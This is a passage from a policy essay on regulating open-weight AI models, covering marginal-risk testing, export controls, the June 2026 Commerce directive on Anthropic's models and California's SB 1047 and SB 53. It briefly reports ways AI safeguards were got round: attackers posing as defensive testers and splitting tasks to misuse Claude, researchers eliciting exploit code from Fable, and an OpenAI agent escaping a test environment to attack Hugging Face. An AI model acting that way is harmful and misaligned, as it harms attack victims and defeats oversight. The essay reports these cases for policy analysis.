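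Wallace and colleagues compared the retrained gpt-oss with o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had judged to be below its "High" danger level. In biology, a model reaches that level if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats. The retrained gpt-oss scored one point higher than o3 on one of OpenAI's own biology tests and lower on the others. In tests by SecureBio, an outside nonprofit, it scored about the same as o3 and three to five points higher than DeepSeek's R1. It stayed below o3 in hacking, and none of the models completed any of the simulated network attacks without hints. The researchers concluded that gpt-oss might add a little to what open models could do in biology, and this contributed to OpenAI's decision to release it. The addition may be smaller than they measured, because they did not give the rival open models the same hostile training.

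This result favours open release, but OpenAI got it by testing a model before publication and would presumably have acted differently if the result had been worse. It also shows that researchers can anticipate some misuse, at least the kinds they already know to look for.

Wallace and colleagues also warned against relying on marginal risk alone, because a series of releases can make open models very dangerous even if no single release makes much difference. If ten developers each raise the best open score by three points, the score rises by thirty, but each developer can truthfully say it added only three. Something like this has since happened in hacking. Less than a year after the gpt-oss study, AISI tested GLM-5.2, the predecessor of GLM-5.3, on a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. The model got roughly a third of the way. The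 two tests differ, so the comparison is loose, but open models have clearly improved at hacking.

### Misuse of closed models

Attackers also misuse closed models. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude to attack about thirty organisations and broken into a few of them. The hackers told Claude that they worked for a security company doing defensive tests, and split the attack into small tasks that looked innocent on their own. By Anthropic's estimate Claude did 80 to 90% of the work, though it sometimes invented login details that did not work. Kapoor and colleagues had pointed out in 2024 that a defender and an attacker may both ask a model to find flaws in software, and that the developer of a closed model cannot easily tell them apart.

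Anthropic detected the activity in mid-September, investigated for about ten days, closed accounts as it identified them, and notified the victims and the authorities. If the group had run an open-weight model on its own machines, Anthropic could not have done this, and the victims would have had to discover the attack themselves.

When Senator Chris Murphy cited Anthropic's report as a reason for urgent regulation, LeCun replied on X, "You're being played by people who want regulatory capture." He said they were using "dubious studies" to get open models regulated out of existence. Some security specialists also complained that Anthropic had published too little technical detail for others to check its account. LeCun has a point, because an attack carried out with a closed model is strange evidence for restricting open ones. But the case does show one advantage of closed models, that Anthropic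 was in a position to notice the attack, and LeCun attacked the company's motives without addressing it.

A year later attackers were using both open and closed models. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, reports the NCSC's statement of 24 November that AI-assisted attacks had risen markedly since September. The agency attributed the lower cost of attacks largely to freely available hacking software, combined with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". The resellers sell access to closed models without permission. According to the NCSC, the attackers exploited no new weaknesses, and the tools gave them no ability that a typical attacker lacked. Whitehouse (2026), in *CTO at NCSC Summary*, quotes the agency's explanation that the change was in how quickly and persistently they could attack at low cost.

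Both sides can use this evidence. Attackers who cannot get one kind of model evidently turn to the other, as the substitution argument predicts, and they could still have used resellers if every open model had been closed. But the developer of a closed model can cut off any reseller it finds, while no developer can withdraw a model that people have already downloaded. AISI estimated that one long run of its simulated attack cost about $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek's V4-Pro. V4-Pro was also the weakest of the four models, but an attacker who tries thousands of badly defended targets may not need a better one. An assessment of marginal risk based only on capability, and not on price, will miss this kind of harm.

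### More computing power as a check

Zuckerberg defends openness with an argument that applies even if bad actors gain from it. In his public letter of July 2024, he argued that if everyone has similar generations of models, governments and institutions with more computing power will be able to check bad actors who have less. More computing power helps because it can run more copies of the same model to look for flaws at once. In the essay that Meta published in August 2026, he extended this into a general theory of safety as a balance of power. He wrote that if only one person had superhuman hacking ability, they could break into almost any system, but if everybody has it, everybody's systems become more secure.

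Zuckerberg cited an incident from that summer, in which an agent from OpenAI, a closed developer, escaped from a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models. He wrote that Hugging Face had relied on widely available open models to patch vulnerabilities.

The theory works best against small criminals and does not fit the PLA, which has a state's resources and is one of the large actors. Zuckerberg treated China as a separate problem in 2024, arguing that it would probably steal closed models anyway. In 2026 he also supported continued export controls on chips. His argument depends on them, because the democracies can count on having more computing power than China only if something limits China's supply.

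Computing power may also be the wrong measure, even against criminals. An attacker needs only one flaw, while a defender has to fix all of them and then get people to install the repairs. Epoch AI reported on 29 October 2026 that GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the update, for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. More computing power would not have helped the defenders much, because they had already repaired those flaws and lacked only the time to deliver the repairs. Martin (2026) reports in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that Dave Chismon of the NCSC argued in September that defenders cannot yet use AI as freely as attackers can. At that point software makers had been issuing patches at record rates for months and nobody had observed a comparable rise in attacks, which gave Zuckerberg's position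 some support, but the NCSC reported such a rise two months later.

Biology is harder for him still. David Wroe of the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, in Open Forum's *Balance of terror*, wrote that Zuckerberg had "exempted biological threats" from his strategy, and took this as a sign that the strategy is unreliable. The August essay contains no such exemption. Zuckerberg wrote there that biological and chemical risk calls for "additional humility", because there are few precedents to show how likely it is. He noted that people have been able to make harmful compounds for decades and have rarely done so. If harmful examples begin to emerge, he wrote, "we should adjust our strategy". Meanwhile AI developers should keep reducing these risks in their models, and governments should control physical materials and speed up the approval of new treatments. (Wroe was also responding to an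 article by Zuckerberg in the Wall Street Journal that week, and may have taken the exemption from there.)

Wroe misdescribes the essay, but he noticed a real problem. None of those measures relies on defenders having more computing power. A government with a thousand times as many chips as a terrorist can design a vaccine sooner, but it still has to test, manufacture and distribute it. Waiting for harmful examples is also a poor plan if the first one could be a pandemic. Platformer's column *Superintelligence is a dragon*, whose author discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic, objects that Zuckerberg never explains how he would handle "a harm we can't iterate our way out of".

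Elsewhere in the essay, Zuckerberg leaves room for delay. He opposes a fixed review period for new models, and warns that America could lose its lead by holding one back for even a month. But he also wants the US government to see new models while they are still in training, and perhaps to have "some period of advantage" in using them. He accepts that taking more time over new risks may be safer when American developers are more than a few months ahead, which is when adversaries have no equal model to use.

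## What governments can control after a model is released

Advocates of open release leave it to governments to control misuse. How well governments can do that depends on the user. Suppose an American company publishes the weights of a model that writes persuasive messages and finds flaws in software. Four users download it: a fraudster in Ohio, an American employer, a ransomware gang abroad and a Chinese military research institute.

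### Four users of one model

Federal law already makes it a crime to defraud people over the internet or break into their computers, whatever tool the offender uses, so Congress does not need to pass a law about AI to cover a fraudster who uses it. The police still have to find the fraudster. The developer of a closed model could give them a record of what the fraudster asked it, but when somebody runs downloaded weights at home, the only record is on that person's own computer.

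The employer is the easiest to control. If it uses the model to sort job applications and unfairly rejects older applicants, it breaks employment law. Regulators can find it and fine it, and its lawyers want to keep it out of court. According to *Recommendations* from NTIA, an agency of the US Commerce Department, several enforcement agencies have indicated that their existing powers extend to AI.

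American law also applies to a foreign gang that attacks American victims, but arresting its members takes the help of the country they are in. In May 2024 the US Justice Department charged Dmitry Khoroshev, a Russian, with running the LockBit ransomware group. Russia does not extradite its citizens, so he is safe from American arrest while he stays there. Rostislav Panev, whom prosecutors accused of writing code for the same group, was in Israel, which extradited him to the United States in March 2025.

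In practice, no rule on how models are used constrains the PLA institute. The Chinese government wants the work done, so Chinese law will not stop it. An American grand jury indicted five PLA officers in May 2014 for hacking American companies, but none has stood trial. Unlike hacking, analysing foreign news with a language model is not a crime, and no treaty forbids it. Meta's licence did forbid it, but that did not stop the institute.

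Regulating uses therefore works well inside countries with functioning courts, where most misuse may occur, but it fails in the case that made this dispute famous.

Governments can also protect potential victims without restricting the people who use the model. The NTIA expected that the most effective measures would often come "downstream of the model weights", such as better filters for scam emails or restrictions on dangerous physical materials. A filter works equally well against domestic and foreign scammers. This is good support for LeCun's side, as long as the defence exists and people can install it before an attack.

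### Published technology and export controls

To keep a model from the gang or the PLA, a government has to act before they get the file. The obvious American tool is export control, but according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations*, the rules do not apply to software that is published or that results from fundamental research. Reagan gave science much the same protection in 1985. The Code of Federal Regulations (2024) counts unclassified software as published once it is available to the public "without restrictions upon its further dissemination".

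This has an odd result. The government can require a licence from a company that sells a model to Chinese military intelligence. If the company instead posts the weights on a public website, where Chinese military intelligence can download them along with everybody else, it probably needs no licence. (The first LLaMA may have been a different matter, because Meta gave it only to applicants it had approved.)

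The exemption is a policy choice, and it already has an exception. Encryption source code printed in a book is outside the rules, but the same code on a disk is subject to them. Officials could presumably write a similar exception for weights, but the Biden administration chose not to. In January 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* added a control on the weights of certain advanced closed models. Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* explains that the threshold was 10^26 computing operations in training and that the control did not cover open-weight models. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it was withdrawing the framework, which nobody had enforced.

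The bill that Michael McCaul invoked after the ChatBIT report, US Congress' *Enhancing National Frameworks for Overseas Restriction of Critical Exports Act* (2024), or ENFORCE Act, would have gone further. It would have let the president require a licence to export a "covered" AI system, or for an American to help develop or operate one. A system was covered if it had, or "could foreseeably be modified to exhibit", abilities that seriously threaten national security, such as making weapons of mass destruction easier to build, automating cyberattacks or evading human control. Such a system was covered whatever safeguards it had. The definition expressly included weights, and the phrase about modification fits open-weight models particularly well because anyone can fine-tune them.

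McCaul nevertheless assured his colleagues in the House Foreign Affairs Committee that the bill would allow controls on closed systems without "affecting open-source models". City Journal's *Keeping American AI on the Cutting Edge* gave a similar assurance, because the Bureau's own rules prohibit controls on open-source software. But the Bureau can change its own rules, and the bill as introduced contained no exception for open models. If McCaul was right that the bill left open models alone, it would not have addressed the PLA's use of Llama. The committee approved the bill by 43 votes to 3 on 22 May 2024, and LegiScan's *US HB8315* (2024) lists no later action.

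Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, accepts that developers lose control once they publish weights, but argues that export controls can still work "only at the right chokepoints". Computing hardware is a plausible chokepoint because, unlike model weights, it can't be copied. In November 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) introduced a licence requirement for advanced chips going to overseas data centres that supply large amounts of computing power to companies based in China and certain other countries. Without such a rule, a Chinese company that could not buy the chips could rent them abroad. The rule will probably slow the training of new Chinese models more than the use of published American ones, because an army will be able to get the hardware to run Meta's largest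 open model if two desktop computers are enough.

### Why the NTIA advised monitoring

President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI led the government to consider restricting open weights. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) weighed restricting them, monitoring them, and promoting openness. On 30 July 2024, it recommended monitoring (NTIA, 2024). It found the evidence on marginal risk insufficient either to justify restrictions or to rule out future ones. A ban would also have made it harder to collect more evidence. A restriction in one country does limited good if others do not adopt it, since developers elsewhere can keep publishing weights.

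The plan was for the government to choose indicators to monitor for each risk, set thresholds and prepare responses, which could go as far as requiring a licence before release. Closed models would serve as an early warning, because open models tend to acquire the same abilities later. The NTIA called this delay the "policymaking runway". It warned that restrictions work best before an ability appears in any open model, because the ability may be impossible to remove afterwards.

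This was sensible advice for 2024, but it relied on a capacity that the NTIA admitted the government did not have. It also requires enough time to act. By Raschka's measure of general ability, the gap was about three months in December 2026, and few agencies can assess a danger, consult the public and write a rule in that time.

### The directive of June 2026

In June 2026, the Commerce Department restricted access to two AI models three days after their release. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both were the same underlying model. Fable had strong safeguards for general use, while Mythos had fewer and went only to selected partners for defensive security work. On the evening of 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before any foreign national, anywhere in the world, could have access to either. He threatened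 criminal and civil penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reports that officials feared military intelligence services in China, Russia or elsewhere might use the models.

The order also covered foreigners inside the United States, including those who worked for Anthropic. It did not cover Americans, but they lost access too. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it turned both models off for everyone.

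The immediate cause was a report by researchers at Amazon, who had found a way round Fable's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code demonstrating an attack. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) quotes David Sacks as saying that this enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". Sacks said that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied that every model it tested could write the same demonstration, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and China's Kimi K2.7. If that is right, the marginal risk was close to zero, and the order denied foreigners access to Fable but not to the ability that worried officials.

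The legal basis was also doubtful. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) says the letter relied on two powers, one over emerging technologies essential to national security and another to require licences where goods might reach military intelligence users in countries of concern. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that the second power concerns a short list of countries, while the order covered all foreigners. It also doubts that answering a user's question counts as exporting the model, because the user never receives the weights and the Bureau had previously treated cloud computing as a service outside its rules. The company Legion Legaltech sued on 23 June.

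Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that on 26 June the department dropped the licence requirement for Mythos 5 for a list of approved organisations. The department lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable became available again the next day. Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also blocked more harmless requests. It also promised the government early access to future models for testing. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that Lutnick kept the option of reimposing the controls.

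The order took effect within hours only because the models were closed. If Anthropic had published the weights on 9 June, people around the world would have had copies by the 12th, and the exemption for published software would probably have applied. American export law therefore has less force over open models than over closed ones, which their developers can already monitor and withdraw.

In Paris that week, LeCun objected to the kind of measure rather than the evidence for it. He accepts state control of how models are used but not of who can have them, and the order restricted who could have a model without punishing anyone for misuse. He objected even though the models were closed and belonged to Anthropic, which he accused at the same fair of "basically lobbying to essentially make open source illegal", according to French Tech Journal.

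LeCun also had a good point about democracy. An elected government made the decision, but the French and Indian users who lost access had not elected it. Some European lawmakers called Washington's power a "kill switch" and wanted AI of their own. An open model that Europeans had already downloaded would have kept working. But LeCun's position does little to stop the PLA institute. Rules on use cannot be enforced against it and he rejects rules on access, so he has to accept that it will have the model and argue that the harm is small.

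### The case against a ban

A week after the directive, Nathan Lambert and Kevin Xu, who both write technology newsletters, warned in *Banning Open Source AI Would Be A Mistake* (2026) that the government might go on to ban open models. They argue that open-source software has let students learn without paying large companies, helped people start businesses and kept monopolies in check, as Linux did with Windows. They expect open models to do the same against Anthropic and OpenAI. Many American start-ups already build on Chinese open models because they cannot afford the closed ones. Lambert and Xu write that restricting open models because of China would discourage American developers and push the rest of the world towards Chinese models.

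Lambert and Xu make a strong case on competition, but their case on safety relies too much on the analogy with software. They repeat the saying that with enough eyeballs "all bugs are shallow", which is true of code because programmers can read it and release a corrected version. Nobody can find a dangerous ability by reading billions of model weights, and releasing a corrected model does not replace the copies that attackers have kept. Lambert and Xu do concede that the security implications of the most capable open models are "worth monitoring".

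Supporters of open models are arguing against a ban, and governments have milder options. Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* calls banning open models "a terrible idea" but argues that this is no reason to exempt them from requirements to reduce risk. By September 2026, a ban on Chinese models was at least under discussion. Lawfare reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had said sanctions were "on the table", and that Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and more than 230 other organisations had signed a letter against broad restrictions.

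### California's two bills

Supporters of regulating developers and supporters of regulating uses clashed most clearly over SB 1047, a Californian bill that the state legislature passed in August 2024. It would have applied to models that took more than 10^26 operations and over $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to write a safety plan, test whether the models could cause "critical harm", such as mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from a cyberattack, and take reasonable care to prevent it. The bill would have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm, and it would have let the state's attorney general sue them.

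Suppose the foreign gang fine-tuned an open model and used it to shut down a power grid. Under a law that regulates only how models are used, only the gang would be guilty. Under SB 1047, a court could also consider whether the developer, knowing that users can remove safeguards, had taken reasonable care before publishing the model. The bill required developers to be able to shut down the copies they controlled, but not other copies, which no developer can shut down.

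Meta opposed the bill, as did LeCun and Ng, who objected that it regulated a technology instead of its applications. The writer Jonathan Taplin defended it in The Hill's *Move fast and break things?*. He argued that open source let Meta profit while taking "no responsibility for what goes wrong", although the company had given up the ability to see what users did with its models. He called the bill light-touch, which was fair for developers that keep their weights private, but its duty of reasonable care might have prevented others from publishing the weights of the most capable models.

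Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. He objected that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, regardless of whether they were used in high-risk settings, and that smaller models might be just as dangerous. His point about high-risk settings is close to Ng's argument. But Newsom also wrote that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, so he did not accept that governments should intervene only after somebody misuses a model.

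A year later he signed SB 53, which has been in force since January 2026. It requires developers of the most heavily trained models, if they have annual revenue above $500 million, to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and to follow it. They must report on each new model when they release it, and tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. The law also protects employees who report dangers, and fines can reach $1 million per violation. It does not impose a general duty of reasonable care or ban the release of models that pose an unreasonable risk, so a company may publish risky weights if it discloses how it judges risk and follows its own rules. The duty to report incidents also suits closed models better, because the developer of an open model may first learn of an incident from news reports.

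### Whether developers share the duty

Even if governments should control misuse, researchers and companies may still have a responsibility to help prevent it. The police are responsible for catching poisoners, but a chemical supplier should still ask questions before sending cyanide to a stranger. LeCun would also have to show that the government's responsibility replaces the developer's.

One reason to doubt this is that developers can foresee a good deal of the misuse they might be blamed for. Meta listed military use in its licence, and OpenAI tested gpt-oss for dangerous biology before publishing it. Another reason is that, as Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) stress in *Beyond the Binary*, nobody can recall open weights and existing governance is not equipped for the risks. A company can fix a fault in its closed model the same week it finds it, but it can't do this with open weights,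 so it has reason to take more care before releasing them.

The order of events is an even stronger objection to the premise. A developer can withhold the weights before release, and a government with the legal power can order it to, but neither can control the copies afterwards. A developer that publishes the weights therefore takes away one of the state's options instead of leaving the whole decision to it. American export rules exempt published software, so under them the developer may be the only party that ever decides whether the weights are released. Anyone who thinks elected governments should make these choices has a reason to want developers to wait until a government has examined the model.

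LeCun would question the legitimacy of control by an AI company's unelected managers. French Tech Journal reports that he thinks it arrogant to leave control of AI to a small group. But the managers who publish a model are unelected too, and their decision also affects people who had no say in it. His objection is therefore a better argument for public rules about release than for letting developers release what they like.

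Developers may also be bad judges. They know their model but seldom know much about armies or epidemics, and they have a financial stake in the answer. Governments have weaknesses too. The NTIA said in 2024 that the US government could not monitor or respond effectively to many of the risks. S&P Global (2026) reports that the Commerce Department cut off two models in June 2026 on disputed evidence and without a review by other agencies, and that Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told a House committee the review was not required. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) calls for abandoning export controls that do not achieve their aims and argues that the firms providing access to models are often best placed to act. Such firms can intervene when a gang rents an open model from a hosting company, but not when it runs its own copy.

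The most practical worry is that a company with a duty to be cautious can easily use it to favour partners and hold back rivals. A company that withholds a dangerous model from the public usually still gives some organisations access. Anthropic chose which organisations could use Mythos 5, and Lambert and Xu complain that it also weakened its most advanced model for customers who were using it to improve another developer's model.

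A law with published tests and a right of appeal would limit both that power and the government's. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, through a process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Open weights raise another legal problem, because publishing them may count as speech under the US Constitution. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) considers this unsettled and wants any licensing system to include free-speech protections regardless.
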